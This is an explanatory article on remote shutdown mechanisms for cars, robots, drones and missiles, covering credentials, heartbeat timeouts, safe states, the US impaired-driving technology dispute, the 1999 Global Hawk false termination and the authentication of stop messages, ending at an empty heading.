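# Remote shutdown of autonomous vehicles and weapons, and who holds the credentials

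## What a remote shutdown does and how it can fail

A remote shutdown, popularly called a "kill switch", is a command sent from a distance that stops, recalls or disables a machine. Manufacturers, armed forces and researchers build such mechanisms into cars, drones, missiles and robots. The shutdown has to work whenever someone needs it, and the wrong person must not be able to use it. This is harder to achieve with machines that act on their own, because a driverless taxi or an autonomous weapon has no driver or pilot to take over if the command fails to arrive.

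OnStar, General Motors' subscription service for emergencies, navigation and theft recovery, first ended a car chase on 18 October 2009. Early that morning in Visalia, California, a man with a shotgun took a Chevrolet Tahoe equipped with OnStar from its owner, Jose Ruiz. Ruiz reported the robbery to an officer and agreed to let OnStar track the car. According to a General Motors press release, OnStar's advisors verified the theft and the owner's request, located the Tahoe by satellite and blocked its ignition, so that the thief could not restart the engine if he switched it off. Once officers had the car in sight, they asked OnStar to slow it down. Krisher (2009), in *High-speed chase ends when OnStar halts stolen SUV*, reported that the next command disabled the accelerator pedal and that the car gradually rolled to a halt, 16 minutes after OnStar first heard of the theft.

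### The parts of the mechanism

Every remote shutdown needs the six parts that worked together in Visalia: a person with authority, a credential, a link, a receiver, an actuator and a safe state.

Three parties shared authority over the shutdown in Visalia. Ruiz, as owner, gave consent; the police chose the moment, since they could see the road around the car; and an OnStar advisor sent the command. A credential proves the right to give that command, and it may be a code, a cryptographic key, a login or a physical token. General Motors' release describes how the advisors checked the story, but not how the car verified that the command came from them. That verification matters just as much, because without it the car would also obey a correctly formatted command from a thief.

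The link carries the command, nearly always by radio. The receiver, a unit on the machine, picks up the command and checks whether it is valid. The actuator turns the command into a physical change. In the Tahoe, the actuator was the engine control, which cut power. The safe state is the condition the machine should reach after a shutdown. The Tahoe slowed to idle speed while its power steering and brakes kept working, so the thief could still avoid other traffic.

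*Athena* (2026) describes a tracked rescue robot with a remote stop that cost its builders less than €90. The operator carries a handset with a stop button, and possession of it is in effect the credential. The handset sends the button's state over three kinds of radio connection, with a range of about 20 metres through obstacles and more than 70 metres in the open. A receiver on the robot holds one pin of a small processor at high voltage, and the motors run only while the pin stays high. If no data arrives over any of the three connections for 300 milliseconds, the robot stops by itself. Engineers call this kind of regular signal a heartbeat.

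### Failed stops and false stops

A failed stop is a properly ordered shutdown that happens too late or not at all. A false stop is a shutdown that no authorised person ordered, whether a fault, an accident or an attack caused it.

A remote stop can fail simply because the machine is out of radio range. In early trials for *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024), a robot rolled out of range just before the stop command reached it, and its motor controller kept executing the last command it had received. The team then added a watchdog timer to the motor controller board to halt the motors when new commands stop arriving.

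A false stop on a road can be dangerous. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) considers a remotely driven car that brakes hard because it has lost its connection. The driver behind can see a red light or a child in the road and prepare to brake, but has no such warning of a lost connection. Attackers can also cause false stops. In *Remote kill switches meant to secure cars could create new risks*, Woods described two anti-theft immobilisers with default passwords that an outsider could guess, and warned that someone might halt all the vehicles in an area at once. An ordinary fault can also strand many cars at the same time, as in the robotaxi outage in Wuhan.

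The 300-millisecond limit on the Athena robot shows why reducing false stops tends to delay necessary ones, and vice versa. Its faster radios send 20 messages a second, so the limit allows for about six missing messages in a row. Suppose a robot had only one such radio, and one message in ten went missing at random. Six consecutive losses would occur about once every 15 hours of running. With a limit of 200 milliseconds, four losses would trigger a false stop, which would happen six or seven times an hour. With a limit of a full second, false stops would be very rare, but a robot moving at two metres a second would travel two metres out of contact before it reacted, instead of 60 centimetres. Real radio losses come in bursts, so the true rate of false stops would be higher. Other design choices involve the same trade-off.

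| | Failed stops | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| Make the stop easier to trigger: a short heartbeat limit, many credential holders, few checks | Fewer. The machine halts even when the link is poor or one of the holders is asleep | More. A brief radio gap, a careless holder or one stolen password can halt the machine |
| Make the stop harder to trigger: a long heartbeat limit, few credential holders, several people who must agree | More. The order may wait for a missing person, or the machine may run on out of contact | Fewer. Short gaps have no effect, and a thief needs more than one credential |

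Some measures at least partly avoid the trade-off between missed stop orders and needless stops. The Athena robot stops only when all its radios fall silent, so each extra radio makes a needless stop less likely. It also gives a stop order another way through. But each radio adds hardware and gives an attacker another target.

Neither term covers a stop that an authorised person orders on a mistaken belief. In July 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, forced one of its cars into a parking lot in San Mateo, California, and alerted the police, who detained two 15-year-old passengers (Associated Press, *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo*, 2026). A Waymo employee watching the interior cameras reportedly believed that one of them had a real firearm (LCCN, *Robotaxi Becomes Robocop*, 2026), but it was a toy that fires gel beads. The stop may have been sensible anyway, since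 the two were hanging out of the windows. Guarding against this kind of error requires rules on who may order a stop and on what evidence, because a better link or credential would not prevent it.

### Checking who sent the command

Authentication checks that a command came from a holder of the credential and that nobody altered it on the way. Chattopadhyay and Lam (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle*, use a standard list of threats to computer systems, two of which can cause the errors above. Spoofing, in which an attacker poses as someone else, can produce a false stop. Denial of service, in which an attacker blocks the link, produces a failed stop, or a false one if the machine relies on a heartbeat. Chattopadhyay and Lam point out that the usual defences rest on cryptography, which requires someone to manage the keys, and that key management depends on a decision about whom to trust.

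A cryptographic key is a long number that a computer uses to protect or check messages. A common length is 128 binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different keys, far too many for anyone to try them all.

A message authentication code is a short tag that the sender computes from the command and a secret key. The machine holds the same key, repeats the computation and rejects the command if the two tags differ. If an attacker changes even one digit of the vehicle number, the tags will no longer match. The method is fast and suits small processors, but anyone who extracts the key from the machine can forge commands. The danger is greatest with a fleet key, which all the machines in a fleet share, because a thief who extracts it from one car can then command all the others.

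Digital signatures avoid that weakness by using a matched pair of keys. The sender signs the command with a private key, and the machine checks the signature with a public key. A thief who dismantles the machine finds only the public key, which cannot produce signatures. Operators must still protect the private key, and they often keep it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs commands internally so that the key never leaves it. This prevents copying, but an intruder who takes over an operator's account can still submit a stop command, and the module will sign it.

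A valid tag or signature does not by itself prevent replay, in which an attacker records a genuine command and sends it again later. To prevent replay, the command must include a counter or a time that the machine checks. Cryptography does not help against jamming, and each check adds a way for a genuine command to fail, for instance when a key has expired or the machine's clock is wrong.

### Four functions under one name

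People use "kill switch" for four functions, and the Visalia case involved two of them. The slowdown stopped a moving vehicle. The ignition block kept it from starting without authorization, just as a permissive action link keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code.

Recalling a machine means sending it somewhere else while it keeps running. In November 2026 a Waymo car met police tape at a crash scene in Phoenix. According to Waymo's account in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, the car backed up, took another street and left after an officer contacted the company's support staff. A recall disrupts traffic less than a stop, but it depends on the machine's navigation, so it is of little use when the navigation is faulty.

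A more drastic shutdown disables the machine permanently, or at least until someone repairs or collects it. At the 2007 driverless car race run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the driver of a chase vehicle could send two radio commands to the robot car ahead. "Pause" held the car until the driver released it. "Disable" killed the engine, and the team had to fetch the car. A pause sent by mistake delays the car by a few minutes, but a mistaken disable on a public road leaves an obstacle that can't be moved by a second command.

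The functions also fail differently when the link breaks. A machine that does not receive a stop command keeps going, whereas one that does not receive permission to start stays where it is, even when it should move. A heartbeat is a repeated permission signal that a machine needs to keep moving. The Athena robot, for example, needs this permission renewed several times a second.

### The dispute over impaired-driving technology

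A US law that its critics call a kill switch tests these definitions. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 directs the government to require technology against drunk and impaired driving in new passenger cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, must write the rule. Under the statutory definition, which NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) reproduces, the equipment must passively monitor the driver's performance for signs of impairment, passively detect a blood alcohol concentration at or above the legal limit, or do both. It must then be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". NHTSA takes "passively" to mean without any direct action by the people in the car.

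Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, wrote that such cars could "be controlled by the government", according to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. Chris Swonger, who heads the Distilled Spirits Council, an alcohol industry trade group, answered that the law involves no switch, government control or data sharing. Swonger is right about control. Mondaq's legal commentary *The Government Mandated "Kill Switch" Coming To A Vehicle Near You* (2026) explains that the car's own software would make the decision and that no federal agency could log in and disable the vehicle. But his assurance about data goes further than the law, because the same commentary notes that the statute does not specify who may receive the driver's data or how long they may keep it.

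The equipment that Section 24220 requires has an actuator and needs a safe state, but it is not a remote shutdown because it has no remote operator, link or credential. A carmaker could add what is missing to a car that already has a data connection, so the critics' worry has some basis. But Section 24220 does not require carmakers to do this, and General Motors was selling cars with everything needed for a remote shutdown in 2008 without any mandate.

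Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky, who led an attempt to strip the law's funding, raises an objection that applies even if no one can control the car remotely. He imagines a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, and whose car then shuts itself down because it classes her as impaired. NHTSA takes the risk of such false stops seriously. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and the agency estimates that even 99.9 per cent accuracy could mean millions to tens of millions of errors, counting both sober drivers whom the system blocks and drunk drivers whom it misses. One error per thousand trips would be more than that, at 227 million a year, if every car had the equipment.

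Because drunk driving is rare, even a very accurate system would stop more sober drivers than drunk ones. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or roughly one trip in 1,800. A system that judged both drunk and sober drivers correctly 99.9 per cent of the time would catch nearly all of those episodes, but it would also block about 227 million sober trips. Almost two interventions in three would therefore fall on a sober driver. Carmakers could reduce these errors by making the system slower to intervene, but more drunk drivers would then get through. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes in which at least one driver was at or above the 0.08 limit. Rana Abbas Taylor, who lost five relatives to a drunk driver in 2019 and campaigns for the rule, says lives are being lost while it is delayed.

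For now no carmaker has to install anything. The law set a deadline of 15 November 2024 for the final rule, with a possible extension of up to three years. NHTSA issued an early request for comments in January 2024. In January 2026 the House of Representatives defeated the defunding attempt by 268 votes to 164, and in February NHTSA told Congress that it knew of no technology that even claimed to come close to 99.9 per cent accuracy. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* (Roy, 2026) proposed outright repeal in April. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Blaze Media, 2026), a column hostile to the mandate, reported that the requirement was still at the pre-rule stage in late October and that a final rule would generally take effect two to three years after NHTSA issued it. The story that the government will be able to switch off 2027 models is therefore wrong about the date as well as the mechanism.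 *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) traces the story through social media and rejects it.

NHTSA has also not settled what a car should do when it detects driver impairment during a trip. If the car detects impairment before it moves, the agency thinks keeping it parked would probably work well. The choice is much harder once the car is moving, because stopping in its lane may cause a crash.

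## Choosing the safe state and the response to a lost link

NHTSA has not settled what a moving car should do once something is wrong, and the same question arises for every remote shutdown. The simplest answer is to cut the power, which works for a factory arm because it stands on a fixed base and its brakes hold the joints once the current stops. A car that loses power on a motorway, with other vehicles close behind, also loses its steering assistance and coasts to a halt, probably in a traffic lane. An aircraft needs power to stay up, or at least to choose where it comes down. A small drone with four rotors cannot glide, so if its motors stop 50 metres up, it hits the ground about three seconds later, at up to 113 km/h depending on air resistance.

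### Stop categories for machines

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, and the US standard, NFPA 79, define the same three categories of stop, as Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* explains.

| Category | What happens | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | Off |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then the motors lose power | Off |
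| 2 | The machine brakes under control and holds its position | On |

Cutting the power at once is the roughest way to stop even a factory robot arm. Universal Robots' *Glossary* classes this kind of stop, category 0, as uncontrolled because each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path. According to Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction*, inertia keeps a joint turning after the power is cut, so the brakes have to engage at the moment of the cut. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* advises against category 0 stops unless they are unavoidable, because they wear the brakes.

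Category 0 has the advantage of needing only a switch that opens and a brake that closes, while a controlled stop needs working motors and a working controller. Universal Robots therefore uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or develops a fault, because the controller may have failed. It uses category 1 for the emergency stop.

Manufacturers differ over when to use a category 2 stop, which leaves the power on. wenglor's *Stop Category* rules it out in the event of danger and allows it only for a change of operating mode, while Universal Robots uses it for protective stops. A control fault could set the arm moving again, so the safety of a category 2 stop depends on the electronics that detect movement. A hovering drone is also stopped with its power on, and it has to land before anyone can safely switch it off.

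### The minimal risk condition on the road

Road-vehicle engineers call the safe state they aim for a minimal risk condition. The engineering standards body SAE International defines it in standard J3016 as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines it almost identically, and calls the movement that gets the car there a minimal risk manoeuvre.

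A car stopped in the middle lane of an unlit motorway is stable, but few people would call it safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem et al., 2026) therefore distinguishes the minimal risk condition from the safe state, which it defines as one that poses no unreasonable risk. The EU regulation blurs this distinction by equating minimal risk conditions with a "safe condition" in its definition of the minimal risk manoeuvre.

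The first international regulation for fully driverless systems has the same ambiguity. A United Nations forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The drafting papers use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car is expected to be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The guidance gives examples of where the car might stop, from its own lane to the nearest parking spot, depending on the situation and what the car can do. SAE observed in April that the text did not require a report when a car reached this condition in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A car that stopped on a level crossing would therefore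 count as a success under that reporting item.

Developers of remotely driven cars often have the car brake to a standstill in its lane as soon as the link fails. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* tests that choice by simulation, using drone recordings of a straight city street. In each of about 186,000 scenes where one vehicle was following another, the front vehicle lost its link and braked at 3.41 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. If the driver behind took one second to react, 8 or 9 per cent of the scenes ended in a collision, depending on the model of driver behaviour. If the driver took two seconds, 49 or 73 per cent did.

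Halving the front vehicle's braking cut the two-second figures to 19 and 35 per cent, but a vehicle that takes longer to stop is more likely to hit something ahead. These percentages are not crash rates, because many of the scenes are successive video frames of the same two vehicles, and the simulation leaves out how often links fail and how often a remotely driven car has someone close behind. The simulation does show that ordinary following distances are short enough for an unexplained stop to cause a crash.

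A proposal from researchers at the Technical University of Munich addresses the risk of hitting something ahead. The operator's screen shows the path the car would follow if the link failed at that moment, and the operator has to keep that path clear. Keeping a long path clear forces the operator to drive very slowly, but shortening it requires nearly full braking, which brings back the risk of being hit from behind.

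Germany has allowed trials of remotely driven cars on public roads since 1 December 2025, under an ordinance limited to five years, according to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. The ordinance requires a system for the minimal risk manoeuvre that is separate from automatic emergency braking. *Safety Blind Spot* points out that the ordinance does not specify what that system must be able to do.

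Even a car that normally drives itself may be unable to stop safely when the link drops. Brettin and colleagues describe a self-driving car that reaches a construction site it was not designed to handle and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. If the link drops halfway, the operator can no longer stop the car, and the driving system is in surroundings where nobody has shown that it can stop safely. Better radio coverage makes this rarer, but nobody can guarantee the link. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose allowing remote operation only where the car can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre on its own, using a system built for that purpose. This would exclude some of the places where remote help is most useful, unless manufacturers pay for the extra system.

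### Two ways to treat silence

A machine can be designed to run until it receives a stop command, or to run only while it receives a regular signal, called a heartbeat. If the link is lost, the first design may fail to stop when ordered to, while the second will stop even though nobody ordered it to. The choice depends on which error is worse and on whether anyone has a reason to break the link deliberately.

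A test robot should have a heartbeat, a regular signal whose loss makes it stop, because someone can walk over and restart it after a needless stop. *AutoRally* (Goldfain, Drews and colleagues, 2018) describes a one-fifth-scale truck that weighs 22 kg and can reach 90 km/h, fast enough to injure someone badly. A relay on the truck disconnects the throttle signal if the handset's radio signal fails or the truck loses power. A separate stop message goes out five times a second to every truck in range, so one button halts them all. The truck has no true emergency stop, which would cut power to the motors, because one would not fit within its limits on size, cost and power.

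A drone should also have a heartbeat, but silence should trigger a manoeuvre instead of a power cut. Hovering for a few seconds costs only battery charge and gives the link time to recover. After that the drone can fly home or land. Both hovering and flying home normally depend on satellite navigation, which a jammer may block along with the command link, and then a slow descent on the spot may be the best option left. (Designers of flight termination systems face the same choice, except that their fallback may be to destroy the vehicle.)

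Both defaults have serious drawbacks for a weapon whose link is jammed. If the weapon runs until told to stop, an enemy who jams the link also stops its owner from calling it off after a mistake or a ceasefire. If it needs a heartbeat to keep running, the same jammer can turn back every weapon in range. Needing a heartbeat also undermines one reason armed forces want autonomous weapons, which is that they can work without a link.

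Designers can ease this conflict by treating flight and attack separately. The weapon keeps flying without a link, but its permission to attack expires after a set time unless the operator renews it. A ten-minute permission would outlast short bouts of jamming, but it would also let a weapon flying at 50 m/s travel 30 km, still permitted to attack, after its owner had withdrawn the order. The permission should be short for a weapon that selects its own targets where civilians are present, since the owner can send another weapon but cannot undo a strike. There is a stronger case for letting an interceptor fired at an incoming missile keep its permission without a link, because it flies only briefly and jamming could otherwise stop it from hitting the missile.

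The Athena handset sends its heartbeat signal automatically, whether or not the operator is paying attention, so the signal shows only that the handset is on and in range. Heartbeats also need the same protection against replay as commands, or an attacker could resend recorded ones to keep the machine running after the operator's signal has stopped.

### The stops on Athena and OpenPodcar2

The Athena rescue robot combines a heartbeat with a direct stop command. Its long-range LoRa radio carries only about nine messages a second, against 20 for each of its other two radios. But when the operator presses the stop button, the handset sends the change at once, so the robot needs the heartbeat's 300-millisecond limit only if all three connections have failed.

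To measure the delay, *Athena*'s builders switched the stop a thousand times in each of five settings. The delay averaged 8 milliseconds with a clear view at 12 metres and 33 milliseconds through a stone wall, with a worst case of 128. With LoRa alone it averaged 249 milliseconds. They timed the release of the stop rather than the stop itself, because lingering voltage in the circuit and the 300-millisecond timer would have distorted the result. The figures are good evidence that commands get through quickly in and around a building, but weak evidence of how quickly they would get through at a disaster site full of rubble and other people's radios.

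Athena's stop cuts all power to the motors. Another button on the handset triggers a soft stop that leaves the power on, which is useful when the arm is holding something, because an unpowered motor cannot support a load. Buttons on the arm are wired to the power switches, so they work even if the small processor that handles the remote stop has crashed.

*OpenPodcar2* applies the same principle to a vehicle that carries a passenger. Soni, Waltham and colleagues (2026) converted a mobility scooter with a hard canopy into a self-driving research vehicle with a top speed of 15 km/h. The vehicle has several ways to stop, and the crudest depend on the least equipment.

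The lowest level is a dead man's handle, a trigger that the experimenter holds throughout the run. Letting go opens a relay that cuts power to the drive motor without involving any software. When the motor loses current, an electromagnetic brake engages automatically. The handle is wired, so jamming cannot affect it, but the experimenter has to ride in the vehicle or walk beside it. It also shows that someone is holding on, which Athena's heartbeat does not.

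At the level above the handle, the control board checks connected devices for a heartbeat signal and cuts the power if the signal stops. A network stop signal can shut the vehicle down more gently if the electronics below it still work. The driving software also stops the vehicle for obstacles. If the software crashes, only the abrupt stops still work.

Anyone who relies on cutting power to stop a machine needs to check what it does at zero volts, as the earlier OpenPodcar shows. It kept the scooter's original motor driver, in which a middle voltage meant "stand still" and zero volts meant fast reverse. A broken wire could in principle have sent the vehicle backwards at speed, and only protective circuits that the manufacturer had not documented prevented this. Soni and colleagues replaced the driver.

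### How much silence to allow

The choice of heartbeat limit looks different for a fast vehicle than for a slow robot. A remotely driven car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a 300-millisecond limit like that of Athena's faster radios, would cover 9 metres before it began to brake. Braking at 6 m/s² would take another 75 metres (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), so the car would need 84 metres to stop.

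Suppose each message has a probability p of being lost, independently of the others. A false stop happens when one message arrives and the next k are lost, where k is the number of messages that fills the time limit. With n messages an hour, this happens about n(1 − p)pᵏ times an hour. At twenty messages a second, n is 72,000. If one message in ten is lost, a limit of two messages gives about 650 false stops an hour. A limit of six gives 0.065 an hour, or about one every 15 hours, the same rate as for a slow robot with this radio.

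Cutting the limit from six messages to two shortens the stopping distance by only 6 metres out of 84, because most of that distance at motorway speed is braking. It also multiplies the number of false stops by 10,000.

The six-message limit works much worse in practice because losses come in bursts. A bridge, a passing lorry or a switch between phone masts blocks many messages in a row. Suppose the link still loses one message in ten, but only in complete blackouts that last ten messages, or half a second, on average. There would then be 720 blackouts an hour. If the chance of recovery is the same at every message, 59 per cent of the blackouts would last for six messages or more.

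| Silence allowed | Distance at 30 m/s before braking | False stops an hour, independent losses | False stops an hour, losses in blackouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s (2 messages) | 3 m | 650 | 650 |
| 0.2 s (4 messages) | 6 m | 6.5 | 525 |
| 0.3 s (6 messages) | 9 m | 0.065 | 425 |
| 1 s (20 messages) | 30 m | practically none | 97 |
| 4.5 s (90 messages) | 135 m | practically none | 0.06 |

To bring false stops back to about one every 15 hours, the designer would have to let the car travel 135 metres out of contact. The average loss rate is the same in both columns, so it is a poor guide to choosing a limit. Designers need to measure how long the gaps last on the roads or sites where the machine will work. A second link helps if its gaps occur at different times, which is less likely when both links use the same mast.

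LoRa sends nine messages a second, so two losses in a row are enough to exceed Athena's 300-millisecond limit. If LoRa were the only radio working and each message had an independent one-in-ten chance of being lost, the robot would stop about 290 times an hour. LoRa is useful for getting a stop order through when the other radios fail, but it could not keep the robot running smoothly by itself.

If the car can steer itself during a gap in the link, it could slow down after 300 milliseconds and commit to a full stop only after several seconds. A driverless taxi that needs no remote driver can usually keep driving through a short gap, and robotaxis halted in traffic show the drawback of stopping too readily.

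### Latching the stop or restarting automatically

The designer has to decide what ends a stop. A latched stop stays in force until someone deliberately releases it, even after its cause has gone. With automatic restart, the machine moves again as soon as the heartbeat returns.

Factory practice favours latching. After a category 0 or category 1 stop, Rainbow Robotics' arms need a restart once the danger has gone, because someone may have reached into the machine while it stood still. A loose wire can also end a stop by accident. Okamoto, Nagata and colleagues (2023), in *OUXT Polaris*, added a latching circuit to their autonomous boat to keep a stop in force even if the contacts of the pressed switch separated.

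Automatic restart suits machines that lose contact often and briefly. In the blackout example with a 300-millisecond limit, a machine that restarted by itself would spend about three and a half minutes of each hour waiting for the link, plus the time it took to slow down and speed up. With a latch, someone would have to release the machine 425 times. But a machine that restarted automatically would stop and start abruptly, and anyone able to jam the link in pulses could partly control when it moved.

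A sensible compromise is to make the restart depend on the cause of the stop. If the heartbeat lapsed for a second or two and the machine's sensors show that nobody has come near, it can resume slowly. If a person ordered the stop, the machine should stay stopped until an authorised person releases it, because its sensors cannot detect whether the reason for the order has gone.

On the road, a strict latch can leave a car in a dangerous place. The EU regulation, as adopted in 2022, therefore allows a limited exception in which an operator, on board or remote, may ask a car that is standing still after a minimal risk manoeuvre to move to a better spot nearby at no more than 6 km/h. The driving system still does the driving. At that speed, moving 100 metres takes a minute. That is a long time to block a junction, but the car is slow enough for people nearby to get out of its way.

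The release needs at least as much protection as the stop. Athena's handset puts it on a separate button, and the boat has stop switches on the outside of its hull that anyone alongside can press. It is reasonable to let many people stop a machine but only a few release it. If the release works only at the machine, a thief with a stolen password cannot set a stopped fleet moving. However, a few seconds of jamming can then stop hundreds of vehicles that the owner has to visit one by one.

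## Building and testing the stop command link

Rocket and missile ranges have decades of experience with stop links, because a rocket that leaves its course can endanger a town within seconds. Each vehicle that needs one carries a flight termination system, separate equipment that ends the flight, traditionally when a range safety officer on the ground sends a command. Depending on the vehicle, the system reaches a safe state by bursting the propellant tanks, cutting the thrust or moving the control surfaces so that the aircraft cannot glide. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), written for the main US test ranges, requires a termination to be irrevocable once it starts, so a false stop usually destroys the vehicle.

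### The loss of a Global Hawk

On 29 March 1999, the US Air Force lost a $45 million Global Hawk, a jet-powered surveillance drone, to a false stop command. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999) records that a healthy aircraft received the commands to arm and destroy itself from a range that had no part in the mission. *Global Hawk UAV crashes at Edwards* (Baker, 1999) reports that the drone crashed on the test range at Edwards Air Force Base in California after about 20 minutes of flight, injuring no one. Thompson, writing in Time, described how it rolled onto its back at 400 miles an hour and dived into the desert. It had shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral, as its designers intended after a termination command.

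The commands came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, more than 250 km away. A crew there was testing a termination transmitter for Global Hawk flights due the following month, according to Flight International. The drone's receiver could not distinguish between stations.

Termination receivers of that generation responded to audio tones on an FM radio signal. Norris, also in Flight International, wrote that the Global Hawk flew home and landed by itself if a constant monitoring tone stopped. Another tone armed the termination system, and a third signal kept the armed system from acting. During the test at Nellis, the aircraft briefly lost the carrier signal that protected it while in a banking turn.

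An FM receiver locks on to the strongest signal, so the ranges also protected the link by transmitting at a kilowatt or more. The drone was about 75 km from Edwards. Because radio power falls with the square of the distance, a transmitter there would have reached it about 11 times as strongly as an equally powerful one at Nellis. But Flight International later reported that no termination transmitter at Edwards was operating during the flight. That is hard to reconcile with Norris's account of a lost carrier, unless the carrier came from somewhere else. On either account, the protection lasted only while a friendly signal reached the aircraft.

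The ranges coordinated frequencies to keep their signals apart, but the rules required this only within a single training area, and Edwards and Nellis were in different ones. The boundaries made sense for low-flying aircraft, because the curve of the Earth blocks signals from distant transmitters. Under normal conditions the radio horizon in kilometres is about 4.1 times the square root of the aircraft's height in metres. At 1,000 metres that is 130 km, so Nellis would have been out of range. Aviation Week's *Faulty signal caused Global Hawk crash* put the drone at 41,000 feet, or 12,500 metres, where the horizon is about 460 km away.

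Wider coordination would have prevented this accident. But coordination works only if everyone with a transmitter keeps to the schedule. The receiver cannot check whether they have, and a saboteur would ignore the schedule. Mistakes can also happen within a single mission. On 9 November 2001, the US Army lost a Strategic Target System missile 55 seconds after launch, while the crew was transferring control from a ground transmitter in Alaska to one aboard a P-3 aircraft. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) records that the missile was under control and within its safety limits when it blew up.

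Ranges still need to coordinate frequencies, because a genuine stop order may not get through on an occupied channel. The receiver also needs authentication to reject commands from the wrong sender.

The Global Hawk programme's first fix was simpler. Lopez reported that engineers removed the drone's flight termination system before it returned to flight on 18 May 1999. This ruled out another false stop of this kind, but it also took away the ground crew's radio command for ending a flight that went wrong.

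### The Enhanced Flight Termination System

The crash led the Air Force to investigate encrypting its termination links, and in April 2000 the Range Commanders Council began a study of what should replace the tones. The result was the Enhanced Flight Termination System, which sends a digital message addressed to one vehicle. *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011) gives its history. Engineers tried prototypes on an F-15B aircraft, and the new receiver completed its qualification tests in 2007. Production equipment first flew on 9 July 2010, more than 11 years after the crash.

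The design for the Enhanced Flight Termination System uses encryption to authenticate the sender of a termination command. Keeping the command secret hardly matters because, as the Range Commanders Council's *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study Phase I* (2002) puts it, "an exploding missile is not a subtle event". The ground station scrambles a 64-bit message with a secret key, and the receiver unscrambles it with the same key. The receiver then checks 40 of those bits against their expected values and rejects the message if any is wrong. A forger without the key can do no better than send a random block, which will unscramble into another random block. The chance that all 40 bits match is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion.

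This method suits a message that fits in a single cipher block. If the system encrypted each block of a longer message separately, an attacker could splice together blocks from different genuine messages. A separate authentication tag, computed over the whole message, prevents that and works for a message of any length.

The designers chose the Triple DES cipher, which applies the older Data Encryption Standard (DES) three times with three different keys. The study noted that a modern computer could break single DES in several hours, but put the strength of Triple DES at 112 bits. It also described the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), then new, as very well suited to the job. NIST, the US standards institute, has disallowed Triple DES for encrypting new data since the end of 2023, so new designs should use AES or an authentication code.

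Ranges have not made authentication universal. The 2002 study left encryption to the discretion of each programme. The Range Commanders Council's 2025 standard has dropped the more elaborate tone system known as high alphabet, but it still includes test requirements for analogue tone receivers alongside those for the enhanced ones. (Some railways also still use radio stop signals with no authentication.)

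### The fields of a stop message

A sound stop message needs four fields. The 2002 proposal covered all four, although it used the address and encryption together instead of a separate tag.

| Field | What it prevents | In the 2002 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A command for one machine stopping another | 16 bits for the range, 4 for the transmitter, 20 for the vehicle |
| Command | Confusion between a link check, an arming order and a stop | 6 bits, enough for 64 commands |
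| Counter or time | Replay of an old command | A 12-bit counter |
| Authentication tag | Forged or altered commands | The 40 target bits, checked after decryption |

The remaining six bits carried a link check and data for the user. Several aircraft can share a frequency if each message includes a vehicle number. Tow described a ground system, due at the end of 2011, that would handle five vehicles per mission and two missions at once. If an operator wants to stop a whole fleet with one message, a digital signature is safer than a fleet key.

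The receiver compares the counter in each message with the last one it received. Suppose the ground station sends a check message numbered 1, an arming command numbered 2 and another check message numbered 3. If an attacker records the arming command and plays it back, the receiver ignores it because 2 is lower than 3. Crews can therefore test every real command by radio before a flight. With the older secure tones, they never transmitted the real arming and destruct codes before launch, so that eavesdroppers couldn't record them.

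The proposed counter still allows some replay attacks. The ground station sends the current command continuously, but the number rises only when the command changes, so the receiver has to accept repeats of the current number. An attacker with a powerful transmitter could record the latest check message and keep replaying it. The receiver would lock on to the stronger signal and miss the real stop order, and the fail-safe might not act either because the link would appear healthy. Raising the number with every message would prevent this, but a 12-bit counter would run out in under two minutes at 40 messages a second, the rate used in the study's simulations. A 32-bit counter would last more than three years.

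Restarting the counter can also cause a vehicle to accept old commands. The proposal resets the counter at the start of each mission, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which advised on the design, accepted using one key for several missions. This does little harm with a missile that flies only once. But if a drone flies again with the same vehicle number and key, it could accept a termination command recorded during an earlier ground test. The operator can prevent this by continuing the count from one mission to the next or by changing the key.

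A counter can't detect a delayed message. An attacker might jam a car's receiver while recording a genuine stop command from closer to the transmitter. The car never received that command, so it will accept the recording hours later if no newer command has reached it. If each command includes the time it was sent, the car can reject any that are more than a few seconds old, but an attacker may be able to make the car's clock wrong by falsifying the satellite signals that set it. For a moving vehicle, it is sensible to use both a counter and a time limit that allows for ordinary clock errors.

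### How long the tag should be

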